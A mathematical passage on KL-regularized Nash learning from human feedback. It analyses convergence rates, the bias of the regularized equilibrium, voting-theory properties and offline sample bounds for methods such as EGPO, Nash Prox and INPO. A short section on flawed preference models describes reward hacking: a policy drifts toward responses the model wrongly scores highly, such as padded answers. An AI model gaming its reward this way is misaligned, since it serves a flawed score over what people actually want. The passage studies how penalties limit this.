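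The formula for the new distance shows why large steps are safe here. With π' as the opponent, Hoeffding's and Pinsker's inequalities bound the error term KL(π', π_{t+1}) by (η²/4) KL(π', π_t). The formula also subtracts (1 − ητ) KL(π', π_t), which cancels this error when η²/4 ≤ 1 − ητ. At τ = 0.1, that allows step sizes up to about 1.8, regardless of the number of responses.

Plain mirror descent has a convergence guarantee only for γ up to 4τ, while the two-step method can use γ = 2 however small τ is. With γ = 2, the two-step method's error bound shrinks by a factor of e in 5 or 6 iterations at τ = 0.1 and in about 50 at τ = 0.01. Each of these iterations needs two sets of comparisons, one for each opponent.

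### What noise does to the guarantees

Zhou and colleagues also analyze EGPO with estimated win rates. They assume that the error for each response is independent, has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution with variance σ². The expected divergence then satisfies

E[KL(π_τ, π_T)] ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π_τ, π_0) + 4σ² log(3n)/τ

The convergence rate stays the same, but the second term sets a floor that more iterations do not lower. Suppose a developer estimates each win rate from k comparisons, so σ² is at most 1/(4k). With three responses, a floor of 0.01 requires about 2,200 comparisons per response for each of the two opponents in every iteration at τ = 0.1, and about 22,000 at τ = 0.01. The bound is probably pessimistic because it doesn't account for how small steps average errors over many iterations.

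Zhou and colleagues avoid the inner minimization by showing that each half of an EGPO iteration equals one gradient step on a version of the IPO loss. The equivalence requires pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses. For a language model, most such responses are meaningless text, so their implementation instead samples from the current model at a high temperature, which the theorem does not cover.

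Tiapkin and colleagues analyze how accurately the inner problems of Nash Mirror Prox must be solved. If each solution's log-probabilities are within ε̄ of the exact ones, up to an additive constant, the method reaches an exploitability of at most 4√ε̄/τ in the regularized game. This accuracy must hold for every response, including those that training rarely samples. An exploitability of 0.01 at τ = 0.1 then requires ε̄ of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Their batch size for stochastic gradients grows as 1/ε̄², which here is more than 10¹⁴ before constant factors. The result therefore shows that convergence is possible in principle, but it doesn't help in choosing a practical batch size.

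### Nash Prox and the second anchor

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues), a later version of this work, analyzes gradient steps on a model's parameters. It begins with plain self-play, in which the model follows the gradient of its regularized payoff against itself. For pairs of sampled responses, this gradient matches that of online IPO up to a constant factor and the clipping of extreme values.

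The convergence theorem for self-play assumes that τ exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how much the probabilities move when the parameters change, and on whether a small gradient guarantees that the policy is close to its best reply. When the model is a table of logits, it also depends on the smallest probability under μ. Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether this condition is necessary for self-play to converge or only for their proof.

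Their remedy is to add, in each round k, a penalty (1/γ) KL(π, π_k) for moving away from the previous round's result, π_k, to the usual penalty τ KL(π, μ) for both players. Apart from a constant, the two sum to a single KL penalty of strength τ + 1/γ for moving away from a geometric mixture of μ and π_k. Each round is therefore another regularized preference game, with a penalty strong enough to make self-play stable. At τ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the combined strength is 1.01, about a hundred times the original.

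The stronger penalty does not change the final solution. When π_k equals π_τ, the additional penalty and its gradient are both zero at π_τ, so π_τ also solves the new game. The method is a proximal-point scheme that keeps the original penalty. Solving a round exactly would be equivalent to using π_{t+1} as its own opponent, which removes the harmful term in the distance formula.

With approximate solutions, they prove that

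KL(π_τ, π_k) ≤ (1 + γτ/2)^(−k) KL(π_τ, π_0) + 2ε/τ²

The definition of ε uses each response's payoff after penalties, which is the same for all responses at an exact solution. For a single prompt, ε is an upper bound on the square of half the range of these payoffs. A floor of 0.01 requires half the range to be at most about 0.007 at τ = 0.1 and 0.0007 at τ = 0.01. A larger γ reduces the number of rounds but weakens the additional penalty. At τ = 0.01, the guaranteed error shrinks by a factor of e in about 200 rounds with γ = 1 and about 20 with γ = 10. The combined penalty at γ = 10 is only 0.11.

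The full method also has a high-probability guarantee for sampled comparisons, which doesn't require τ to exceed any minimum. For a table of logits and a single prompt, the number of comparisons needed to reach exploitability ε grows roughly as 1/ε². For a broader class of models and many prompts, it grows as 1/ε⁴. Both results need batches that grow during training, because the best reply changes whenever the policy does. They also assume that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal reply, which nobody has established for large language models.

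The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the separate rounds with a moving average of the model's parameters, which serves as the second anchor. The proof does not cover this shortcut. Tiapkin and colleagues tested it in synthetic games with cyclic preferences and a neural-network policy, averaging over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox reached lower exploitability in the regularized game than online IPO, Nash-MD and EGPO within 10,000 steps. Exploitability sometimes rose during training for all the competing methods. Exact EGPO has a strong guarantee, so its weaker result here reflects the neural network and the noisy gradients, or the chosen settings, rather than the two-step update itself.

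### The price of a small penalty

The table below compares the published guarantees for exact updates by the number of steps needed to bring KL(π_τ, π_t) down to 0.01 in a game with three responses. Training starts at μ, where the divergence is at most 5 for τ = 0.1 and at most 50 for τ = 0.01. Step sizes are in terms of η.

| Method | Opponent | Largest step size covered | Steps at τ = 0.1 | Steps at τ = 0.01 |
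|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | mixture m_t | 2/(τ(t + 2)), a fixed schedule | 80,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Mirror descent | current policy | τ/(τ² + 0.5) | 630 | 85,000 |
| EGPO | trial policy | 1/(τ + 7) | 440 | 6,000 |
| Nash Mirror Prox | trial policy | 2/(1 + 2τ) | 35 | 430 |

For Nash-MD and mirror descent, making the penalty ten times smaller requires at least a hundred times as many steps. One factor of ten comes from the weaker pull toward π_τ, and the other from the smaller step size needed to prevent overshooting. For the two-step methods, only the weaker pull increases the number of steps, apart from a logarithmic term. The step count in the EGPO row would be much higher with more responses. With 1,000 responses and τ = 0.1, EGPO's theorem guarantees the same accuracy only after about 124,000 steps.

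These are worst-case numbers, and training can converge much faster in an actual game. Linearizing mirror descent near π_τ in the three-response game, with μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), shows that the best step size reduces the error by a factor of e in about 5 steps at τ = 0.1 and about 435 at τ = 0.01. Both are far below the guarantees, but the number of steps still grows roughly as 1/τ² as the penalty shrinks. The best step sizes, about 1.9 and 0.23, are well outside the range that the theorem covers, so a developer who followed the theorem would train more slowly than necessary, though larger steps have no guarantee.

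Fast or slow, all these methods target π_τ rather than the true equilibrium π*. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, INPO stopped cycling in the three-response game but settled on a policy other than π*. With the reference policy above and τ = 0.1, every method in the table converges to a policy with an exploitability of 0.029.

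## How far the regularized equilibrium lies from the true one

The distance between π_τ and the true equilibrium is a bias that more training cannot remove. One can calculate it exactly from the fixed-point equation.

### An exact formula for exploitability

Taking logarithms of the fixed-point equation gives, for every response y that μ can produce,

P(y ≻ π_τ) = τ log(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z_τ

Now average both sides over responses drawn from π_τ. The left side becomes ½, since a policy ties with itself, and the right side becomes τ KL(π_τ, μ) + τ log Z_τ. Subtracting this average removes the constant:

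P(y ≻ π_τ) − ½ = τ [log(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π_τ, μ)]

The bracket compares the rise in the log-probability of y with the average rise among responses drawn from π_τ. A response beats π_τ exactly when its own rise is above that average. The best reply is the response whose probability has grown by the largest factor, and hence

exploitability(π_τ) = τ [max_y log(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π_τ, μ)]

In the three-response game with μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and τ = 0.1, the share of c grows by 48%, a log-ratio of 0.395. The KL divergence from μ is 0.101, so the exploitability is 0.1 × (0.395 − 0.101) ≈ 0.029.

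The maximum covers only responses that μ can produce, and Liu and colleagues restrict the game to the same responses. The formula also gives the win rate that π_τ guarantees, which is ½ minus its exploitability, compared with ½ for the true equilibrium. In this example π_τ wins at least 47.1% of the time against any policy.

In principle, a developer could estimate the exploitability from the log-probabilities of the trained model and the reference, without training an opponent. This works only if training has converged, and the samples may not include the response with the largest log-ratio.

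### Upper bounds

A log-probability cannot exceed zero and a KL divergence cannot be negative, so the formula implies

exploitability(π_τ) ≤ τ log(1/μ(y)), where y is the best reply to π_τ

Zhou and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a uniform reference policy over n responses. The penalty changes a win rate by τ times the difference between two KL divergences, each between 0 and log n. A policy's duality gap in the original game therefore exceeds its gap in the regularized game by at most 2τ log n. The regularized gap of π_τ is zero, so its exploitability is at most τ log n, which is the bound above with μ(y) = 1/n.

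The same reasoning applies to a training run that stops before it reaches π_τ, with any reference policy. The exploitability of its final policy is at most its exploitability in the regularized game plus τ log(1/μ(y)), where y is the best reply to that policy. Training can drive the first term to zero but has no effect on the second. Zhou and colleagues plot the duality gap of the regularized game down to 10⁻⁶. In the three-response game at τ = 0.01, a policy with a regularized gap of zero still has a gap of 0.009 in the original game, so such a plot can leave out nearly all of the remaining error.

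An opponent need not always give the same response. Averaging the formula over an opponent's policy π gives

P(π ≻ π_τ) − ½ = τ [KL(π, μ) − KL(π, π_τ) − KL(π_τ, μ)]

Zhou and colleagues prove the equivalent statement that π_τ beats π in the regularized game by exactly τ KL(π, π_τ). Dropping the two negative terms shows that an opponent π can beat π_τ by at most τ KL(π, μ).

### When the bias is zero

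The formula for exploitability subtracts an average log-ratio from the largest one. The average is taken under π_τ, which gives positive probability to every response that μ can produce, so it equals the maximum only if all the log-ratios are the same. Since the probabilities under π_τ and under μ each add up to 1, the common log-ratio must then be zero, so π_τ equals μ. Therefore π_τ can be a true equilibrium only if the reference policy already is one.

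Conversely, if the reference policy μ is a true equilibrium, it is also the regularized equilibrium. Every response that μ can produce wins exactly half the time against it, so the factor exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ) is the same for all of them and μ solves the fixed-point equation. Similarly, Wang and colleagues state that a reference policy that is already an equilibrium does not change, and that any other is replaced by a policy closer to the set of equilibria.

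This condition does not involve τ, so weakening the penalty cannot remove the bias. If the reference is an equilibrium, even a very strong penalty causes no bias. The uniform policy is the equilibrium for the first section's population of three equally common types, so a simulation of that game with a uniform reference would show no bias at any penalty strength, even though the bias might be large in other games. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using a lopsided cycle and starting away from its equilibrium.

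No language model meets the condition, because every language model gives some probability to strings of random characters. For the condition to hold, those strings would have to win half of their comparisons against the model's ordinary responses.

### Distance from the true equilibrium

The formula for a general opponent also gives the KL divergence between the two equilibria. Setting π = π* and rearranging yields

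KL(π*, π_τ) + KL(π_τ, μ) = KL(π*, μ) − [P(π* ≻ π_τ) − ½]/τ

A true equilibrium wins at least half the time against every policy, so the last term never adds to the right-hand side, and therefore

KL(π*, π_τ) + KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ KL(π*, μ)

If π* has full support, it ties with every policy, so the two sides are equal. The equation then has the form of Pythagoras's theorem, with KL divergences in place of squared lengths and the right angle at π_τ.

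For every τ, π_τ is therefore no farther from π* than the reference policy μ is. Liu and colleagues prove this assuming that some true equilibrium has full support. That assumption is implausible for language models, again because of the random strings, but this part of their theorem holds without it. The inequality above holds for every equilibrium and is informative whenever μ can produce every response that π* can.

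The table shows the three-response game with μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Its true equilibrium is about (0.364, 0.273, 0.364).

| τ | π_τ | Best reply | Exploitability | KL(π*, π_τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training (μ) | (0.200, 0.500, 0.300) | c | 0.14 | 0.122 |
| 1 | (0.185, 0.471, 0.344) | c | 0.133 | 0.117 |
| 0.1 | (0.275, 0.280, 0.445) | c | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | (0.356, 0.270, 0.374) | a | 0.0045 | 0.0003 |

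At τ = 1 the policy is very close to the reference. At τ = 0.1 most of the excess weight on b is gone, but c has too much weight. At τ = 0.01 the largest error in any probability is about 0.011. The best reply also changes, because the share of a has now grown by a larger factor than the share of c.

### A closer policy that is easier to beat

Wang and colleagues write that a stronger penalty moves the regularized equilibrium farther from the original one, and they illustrate this with a drawing. For the KL divergence, and for games whose equilibrium has full support, one can prove it. Let π₁ and π₂ be the regularized equilibria for two penalties τ₁ < τ₂ with the same reference. Apply the formula for a general opponent twice, once with π₂ playing against π₁ and once with π₁ playing against π₂. The two margins sum to zero, which leaves

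(τ₂ − τ₁) [KL(π₁, μ) − KL(π₂, μ)] = τ₁ KL(π₂, π₁) + τ₂ KL(π₁, π₂)

The right-hand side is never negative, so the policy with the weaker penalty is at least as far from μ as the one with the stronger penalty. It is therefore at least as close to π*, by the Pythagorean equation.

Exploitability does not always follow the same pattern. One example is the same three-response game with the reference policy μ = (0.05, 0.20, 0.75), which produces c most of the time.

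| τ | Exploitability of π_τ |
|---|---|
| no training (μ) | 0.145 |
| 1 | 0.176 |
| 0.3 | 0.209 |
| 0.1 | 0.146 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 |

At τ = 0.3 the regularized equilibrium is about (0.108, 0.084, 0.808). Its KL divergence from π* is 0.473, compared with 0.543 for the reference, so it is closer to the true equilibrium, but it is also easier to beat than the reference. The best reply to μ is a, which beats c and loses to b. Response b does badly against a policy that mostly produces c, so training cuts its share by more than half, which weakens the main protection against a. The share of a doubles but is still too small to help the policy much. The penalty must be weaker for a's share to grow large enough to reduce exploitability.

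The theorems guarantee steady progress toward π* as measured by KL divergence. In this game, training to convergence with any τ between 0.1 and 1 would produce a policy that is more exploitable than the one before training.

### As the penalty goes to zero

With a finite number of responses, log(1/μ(y)) has a maximum, so the upper bound on exploitability goes to zero as τ does. Any limit point of π_τ as τ goes to zero is therefore a true equilibrium. If the game has only one, π_τ converges to it.

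If the game has several true equilibria, π_τ converges as τ → 0 to the one with the smallest KL divergence from μ. Since KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ KL(π*, μ) for every true equilibrium π* and every τ, the same inequality holds for any limit π₀ of π_τ. Only one equilibrium attains the minimum, because mixtures of equilibria are also equilibria and the KL divergence is strictly convex.

Suppose people are indifferent between two responses and prefer both to everything else. Every mixture of the two is then an equilibrium. If the reference produces them with probabilities 3% and 1%, the equilibrium closest to the reference keeps this ratio, so π_τ approaches 75% and 25% as the penalty goes to zero. The reference therefore still affects the outcome in this limit, but only when there is more than one equilibrium.

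The exact formula also gives the rate. For small τ, the exploitability is roughly

τ [max_y log(π₀(y)/μ(y)) − KL(π₀, μ)]

In the three-response game with μ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the bracket is 0.598 − 0.122 = 0.476. The predicted exploitability at τ = 0.01 is therefore 0.0048, close to the exact 0.0045. For equilibria that mix several responses, the bias is thus usually roughly proportional to τ.

If the limit is a single response y, the bracket is zero, since the largest log-ratio and the KL divergence are both log(1/μ(y)). When y beats every other response, the exploitability falls exponentially in 1/τ once the penalty is weak enough. At stronger penalties, it can stay almost constant over a wide range of τ.

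### A good response that the reference rarely gives

The two-response game shows this behavior. If p is the probability that y₁ beats y₂, the solution for any reference policy is

logit π_τ(y₁) = logit μ(y₁) + (p − ½)/τ

where logit q stands for log(q/(1 − q)), the logarithm of the odds. The penalty allows training to add a fixed amount, (p − ½)/τ, to the log-odds of the better response. Whether this is enough depends on how low the log-odds were at the start.

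Suppose that 60% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, but the reference policy produces y₁ only 1% of the time, so its log-odds start at −4.6. The true equilibrium always produces y₁. Any other mixture has an exploitability of 0.1 times its share of y₂.

| τ | Amount added to the log-odds | Share of y₁ | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.7% | 0.097 |
| 0.022 | 4.5 | about 50% | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.6% | 0.0004 |

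The share of y₁ rises abruptly, from 10% at τ = 0.042 to 90% at τ = 0.015. A developer who tried only τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05 might conclude that training has little effect on responses to this prompt, although a somewhat smaller penalty would have changed nearly all of them.

In general, y₁ gets more than half of the probability only if

τ < (p − ½) / log((1 − μ(y₁))/μ(y₁))

For a rare response, the denominator is close to log(1/μ(y₁)). The threshold is proportional to the margin of preference, so a strongly preferred response can start from a much lower probability than a weakly preferred one and still pass one half. If only 51% of people prefer y₁, its probability passes one half only when τ is below 0.0022. But the exploitability at that margin never exceeds 0.01, so failing to find the equilibrium does little harm.

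### Longer responses

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the KL penalty also splits into a sum over tokens, as Munos and colleagues note. But the win rate cannot exceed 100%, however long the response is. The same τ therefore constrains long responses more strongly than short ones.

If a response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 per token (a typical token probability of about 37%), then log(1/μ(y)) = 200 and the upper bound on exploitability is 200τ. Since exploitability cannot exceed ½, this bound is informative only if τ is below 0.0025. With the same average log-probability, the limit is 0.025 for a response of 20 tokens and 0.00025 for one of 2,000 tokens. A developer who uses the same penalty for all prompts therefore gets a weaker guarantee on prompts that call for long answers.

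The bound can be nearly exact. Suppose people prefer one 200-token text to any other output 60% of the time and are indifferent among the rest. At τ = 0.00055, training under the penalty raises the text's log-odds from −200 to only −18, so the policy almost never produces it. An opponent who always produces the text wins 60% of the time, so the policy's exploitability is 0.1, and the bound is 0.11. Even a text that won every comparison would need a τ of 0.0025 or lower to reach a probability of one half.

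People rarely prefer one exact wording, however. Suppose that S is a set of rewordings of the same answer and that all of them have the same win rate against any policy. Adding up the fixed-point equation over the set gives

π_τ(S) = μ(S) exp(P(S ≻ π_τ)/τ) / Z_τ

The set behaves like a single response whose reference probability is the total, μ(S). If the reference gives the better answer 1% of the time, with that probability spread over a huge number of wordings that each have a log-probability near −200, the two-response table still applies. At τ = 0.01 the policy gives the better answer 99.6% of the time, and its exploitability is 0.0004. The bound based on a single wording is 2 at this τ, which is too large to be useful.

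For text, the length of a response matters less than how rarely the reference produces anything equally good. The bound for general opponents, τ KL(π, μ), shows why. Consider an opponent who draws n responses from μ and submits one of them, chosen by any rule. The opponent can submit a response y only if at least one of the n draws is y, so it submits y with probability at most nμ(y). Its KL divergence from μ is therefore at most log n, and its win rate against π_τ exceeds 1/2 by at most τ log n. With n = 1,000 and τ = 0.01, such an opponent wins at most 56.9% of the time, however long the responses are.

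This gives a rough test for when the bias can be large. If a thousand samples from the reference model would include a response about as good as the best reply, the exploitability is at most about 7τ. It can be much larger when good responses are extremely rare under the reference model, such as for a difficult proof that the model almost never completes.

### Penalties used in practice

Published training runs use penalties on both sides of the 0.0025 limit. When Munos and colleagues trained a model to summarize online posts, they tried τ = 0.02, 0.01, 0.008 and 0.005 and chose 0.008. For their RLHF baseline, they tried values from 0.01 to 0.2 and chose 0.05. The same τ restricts an RLHF policy less than a Nash policy, so the larger value does not indicate greater caution.

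Liu and colleagues report running INPO with an inverse step size, 1/η, of 0.002 or 0.01 and the product ητ fixed at ⅓, so τ is about 0.0007 or 0.0033. The table applies three of the results above to these values. The last column gives the lowest reference probability at which a response that 60% of people prefer gets half of the probability in the two-response game. If a response has several equivalent wordings, its reference probability is their total.

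| Training run | τ | Bound for one response with log(1/μ) = 200 | Largest margin for an opponent with 1,000 samples | Reference probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues, largest value tried | 0.02 | uninformative | 0.14 | 1 in 150 |
| Munos and colleagues, value chosen | 0.008 | uninformative | 0.055 | 1 in 270,000 |
| Munos and colleagues, smallest value tried | 0.005 | uninformative | 0.035 | 1 in 490 million |
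| Liu and colleagues, stronger penalty | 0.0033 | uninformative | 0.023 | 1 in 10¹³ |
| Liu and colleagues, weaker penalty | 0.0007 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 1 in 10⁶⁵ |

For single responses of this length, only the weakest penalty gives a bound below ½, and that bound, 0.13, is still a large margin. A 40-token summary with the same log-probability per token has a bound of 0.32 at τ = 0.008. The other two columns are much more favorable. At τ = 0.008, an opponent with a thousand samples from the reference wins at most 55.5% of the time, and the policy adopts a moderately preferred answer even if the reference gives it only a few times in a million attempts. The bias at this setting is therefore probably small where the reference model occasionally answers well, but may be large where it almost never does.

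These numbers describe the policy that training aims for, which a run may not reach. The INPO settings correspond to step sizes of η = 500 for the weaker penalty and η = 100 for the stronger one. The convergence theorem of Liu and colleagues covers step sizes only up to about 0.0013 and 0.0067 at these penalties, respectively. With cyclic preferences as strong as those in the three-response game, exact updates at the INPO step sizes would overshoot and not settle at π_τ. In practice, the model moves much less than it would under an exact update, because the minimization is incomplete. In runs like these, the final model may be farther from π_τ than π_τ is from π*, and neither the theorem nor the bounds in the table limit how far the final model can be from π_τ.

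## Reasons to want the true equilibrium, and reasons not to

Whether the bias matters depends on how far a developer trusts the preference probabilities. The argument for the true equilibrium π* holds only if these probabilities are right for every response a model could produce. A developer who doubts that has a reason to prefer the regularized equilibrium π_τ.

### The case for the true equilibrium

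The true equilibrium, π*, wins at least half the time against every policy, a property that Liu and colleagues call robust alignment. If people's choices between responses are the best evidence of what they want, this is a reason to want π*, because every other policy loses most comparisons to some policy and so can be improved by people's own standard.

Voting theorists reached the same solution, which they call a maximal lottery, with candidates in place of responses and voters in place of annotators. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, credit the idea to Kreweras and its systematic development to Fishburn. They note that the lottery coincides with the equilibrium of the preference game when the set of responses is finite and there is no penalty. If one response beats every other by majority, it is called the Condorcet winner, and the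 maximal lottery always selects it.

When there is no Condorcet winner, its natural generalization is the Smith set, the smallest set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that every Nash equilibrium uses only responses in this set. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) adds that if the set has more than one member, the equilibrium mixes several of them, because each member loses to another. The equilibrium therefore keeps some of the diversity in people's preferences.

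If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the true equilibrium π* always produces that response, and the other 49% never get what they prefer. Someone who wants a model to reflect minority views has a reason to reject π* even if the preference data is perfect.

### What the penalty does to majority rule

No positive penalty preserves these properties exactly, since π_τ produces every response that μ can produce. A weaker version of the Condorcet property holds at every penalty strength, which is that π_τ produces a Condorcet winner more often than μ does. This follows from the exploitability formula, because a Condorcet winner wins more than half the time against any policy that sometimes produces something else.

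However, another response can gain more. Suppose d beats both e and f with probability 60%, and e beats f with probability 90%. The reference produces d and e 10% of the time each and f 80% of the time. Response d is the Condorcet winner, so the true equilibrium always produces it. Solving the fixed-point equation gives these shares:

| τ | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training (μ) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
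| 1 | 0.110 | 0.135 | 0.755 |
| 0.2 | 0.191 | 0.313 | 0.496 |
| 0.1 | 0.377 | 0.375 | 0.248 |
| 0.05 | 0.657 | 0.226 | 0.117 |

At every penalty above about 0.1, π_τ produces e more often than d, although most people prefer d to e and the reference gives them equal probability. This happens because e does so well against f, which π_τ still produces often.

This is how a different voting rule, Borda count, behaves. The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against some pool of responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry reward model with a free score for each response ranks responses by their Borda scores against the pool that supplied the comparisons, and RLHF then raises probabilities in that order. The regularized equilibrium π_τ also raises probabilities in order of a Borda score, but the pool is π_τ itself. Under a strong penalty, π_τ is close to the reference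 policy μ, so the order is the one RLHF would produce from comparisons of reference responses. As the penalty weakens, the outcome moves from Borda's toward the maximal lottery.

The distance from the Smith set also has a simple bound. Let δ be the smallest margin by which a member of the set beats an outsider, and let q be the probability that π_τ produces an outsider. Since π* stays inside the set, it wins at least ½ + δq of its comparisons with π_τ. But no opponent π can beat π_τ by more than τ KL(π, μ), and so

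q ≤ τ KL(π*, μ)/δ

Violations of majority rule vanish as τ goes to zero, but they vanish slowly when majorities are narrow or when μ rarely produces the best responses.

The two equilibria can also differ in how they treat duplicate responses. Halpern and colleagues report that adding an exact copy of a response does not change a maximal lottery, except that the copies split the response's probability. With a KL penalty, this holds only if the copies also split the original's reference probability. If an answer has more total probability under μ merely because it has many wordings, it also gets some extra probability under π_τ. Near-copies can change even the maximal lottery, because a tiny preference for the new version can break a tie.

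### Average welfare

A method can win comparisons and still serve people poorly, because a comparison does not record how much the person cares. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the resulting loss in average utility. In the paper's model, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response and compares responses with Bradley–Terry noise, where a parameter β sets how reliably users choose the response with the higher utility. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

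"Distortion of AI Alignment" shows that the maximal lottery has a distortion of β/(4σ(β) − 2), where σ(β) = 1/(1 + e^(−β)). This is about 2.5 at β = 5 and about 5 at β = 10. If each user supplies a single comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a lower distortion. RLHF without a KL penalty does worse, with a distortion that grows at least twice as fast for large β.

The penalty leaves this ratio intact but changes what it applies to. Let U(π) be the average utility of policy π. Gölz and colleagues show that

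P(π ≻ π') − ½ ≤ (β/4) U(π) − (σ(β) − ½) U(π')

The regularized equilibrium π_τ wins at least half the time against every policy no farther from μ than itself. Setting π = π_τ therefore makes the left side nonnegative for every such π', so the average utility of π_τ is at least (4σ(β) − 2)/β times that of the best such policy.

A policy can meet that guarantee and still provide far less utility than the true equilibrium. In the earlier two-response game, μ gives the better response 1% of the time, and π_τ gives it 2.7% of the time at τ = 0.1. If every user gets a utility of 1 from the better response and 0 from the other, a 60% win rate corresponds to β ≈ 0.41, and the theorem guarantees that π_τ's utility is within 1.4% of the best achievable by any policy no farther from μ than π_τ is. The true equilibrium still provides 37 times as much utility as π_τ.

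Even so, a penalized preference game has a much better guarantee than penalized RLHF, whose distortion can grow exponentially in β. The bad case for RLHF has three responses, a, b and c, and nearly all comparisons involve c. A tiny minority likes b, so b beats c slightly more often than a does, and the reward model scores b above a. Most users, however, get some utility from a and none from b. If the reference almost never produces c, the KL limit restricts the choice to a and b, and RLHF picks b. The preference game avoids this error because it uses the win rate between a and b directly. The example requires the comparisons to come from a distribution very different from μ, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two distributions match.

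Their lower bound also limits what one can claim for π*. They construct a population in which a small minority values one response highly, everyone else slightly prefers the alternatives, and every win rate is exactly ½. Every policy is therefore a true equilibrium, including policies whose average utility is far below the best. Horwitz and colleagues criticize both equilibria on related grounds, because a response that some people love and others find harmful can have the same expected win rate as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable.

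### When the preference model is wrong

Small errors in the preference model make the equilibrium only slightly exploitable, even without a KL penalty. If the model's estimate P̂ is within ε of P for every pair of responses, the equilibrium of the estimated game is exploitable by at most ε in the real game, because any opponent wins against it at most half the time under P̂ and therefore at most ½ + ε of the time under P.

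The argument for a penalty therefore depends on large errors in P̂, which Munos and colleagues expected far from the reference policy. If P̂ wrongly rates one strange response above all others, the unpenalized equilibrium always produces that response, however bad it is. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking when the model gives a score.

A penalty discourages such a response if it is rare under μ. Suppose the preference model wrongly gives it a 90% win rate against everything else. By the two-response formula from the previous section, π_τ then produces it less than half the time only if its probability under μ is below about 1 in 56 at τ = 0.1, 1 in 3,000 at τ = 0.05, and 1 in 5 × 10²¹ at τ = 0.008, the value that Munos and colleagues chose. The weakest of these penalties can still rule out one particular string of gibberish, but it does not protect against a bad habit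 that the reference shows once in a thousand responses, such as padding an answer to make it look thorough.

The same formula also keeps a good response rare if it is rare under the reference policy μ. A KL penalty strong enough to suppress bad responses that the preference model wrongly favors also suppresses good responses that it favors just as strongly. The choice of the penalty weight τ therefore depends on which of the two a developer expects to find among responses that are unlikely under μ.

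The penalty also makes the equilibrium less sensitive to small errors. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, prove a stability result that takes the following form in a preference game. If ε is the largest error in any response's estimated win rate against π_τ, then

‖π̂_τ − π_τ‖₁ ≤ ε/τ

where π̂_τ is the regularized equilibrium of the estimated game. Errors in other comparisons drop out because the matrix of margins is skew-symmetric.

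For example, suppose 50.5% of people prefer one of two responses, but the preference model estimates 49.5%. This error switches the unpenalized equilibrium completely from one response to the other. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the regularized equilibrium changes each response's probability by only 2.5 percentage points. The difference matters to a developer who wants consistent behavior between training runs, but not to one who cares only about exploitability, since neither response loses to the other more than 50.5% of the time.

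### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

The same stability reduces the number of comparisons needed to learn the regularized equilibrium. Zhang, Chen and Jiang study a developer who has n comparisons and cannot collect more. Their method fits a preference model by least squares and solves the regularized game for that model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap of the result is at most a constant times

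(1/τ + 1/τ³) C log(|G|/δ)/n

where |G| is the number of candidate preference models. Earlier work on the same problem had a bound proportional to 1/√n and relied on pessimism, which means deliberately underestimating payoffs that the data leave uncertain. To halve the error, a developer needs twice as much data under the new bound and four times as much under the old one. The improvement comes from the shape of the penalized payoff, which is so curved near its maximum that a small error in the policy costs only the square of that error.

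The theorem's two main assumptions are that one of the candidate models is exactly right and that the data cover every comparison between π_τ and any opponent supported by μ. C measures how good this coverage is. The first assumption excludes the situation that motivated Munos and colleagues, in which the preference model is wrong in ways that more data of the same kind would not fix.

In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the 1/n rate to multi-step games. They assume similar coverage and a function class that can represent the value estimates at every step. They argue that the penalty replaces explicit pessimism because an action that the reference almost never takes stays rare whatever its estimated value. This holds only if the penalty is strong enough. In a preference game at τ = 0.01, the factor that multiplies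 a response's reference probability can approach e¹⁰⁰.

Both papers also give guarantees for approximating the equilibrium by self-play instead of solving for it exactly. Self-play adds an error that shrinks as 1/√T after T steps. This rate is conservative, since exact mirror descent converges linearly.

All of these bounds measure error in the regularized game only. Chen and colleagues present their 1/n rate as an improvement on 1/√n rates for games without a penalty, but those rates measure distance from a different equilibrium. To compare them, one has to add the bias, which is at most proportional to τ for a finite set of responses. The total is then of the form

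A/(τ³n) + Bτ

for small τ. If A and B stay fixed, the best choice of τ shrinks as n^(−1/4), and so does the total. Halving it takes 16 times as much data. For a developer who wants the true equilibrium, these bounds therefore give a slower rate than the older methods do. The statistical advantage belongs to developers who want π_τ for its own sake.

### The penalty's two jobs

The KL penalty makes the game solvable and keeps the model near its starting point, μ. A penalty toward any reference with full support would make the game solvable, even if that reference changes during training. But keeping the model near μ is useful only if the preference model is reliable near μ or the developer knows that μ behaves well.

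*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar division within a single update. INPO pulls the new policy toward the current policy π_t to keep training stable, and toward μ to discourage reward hacking.

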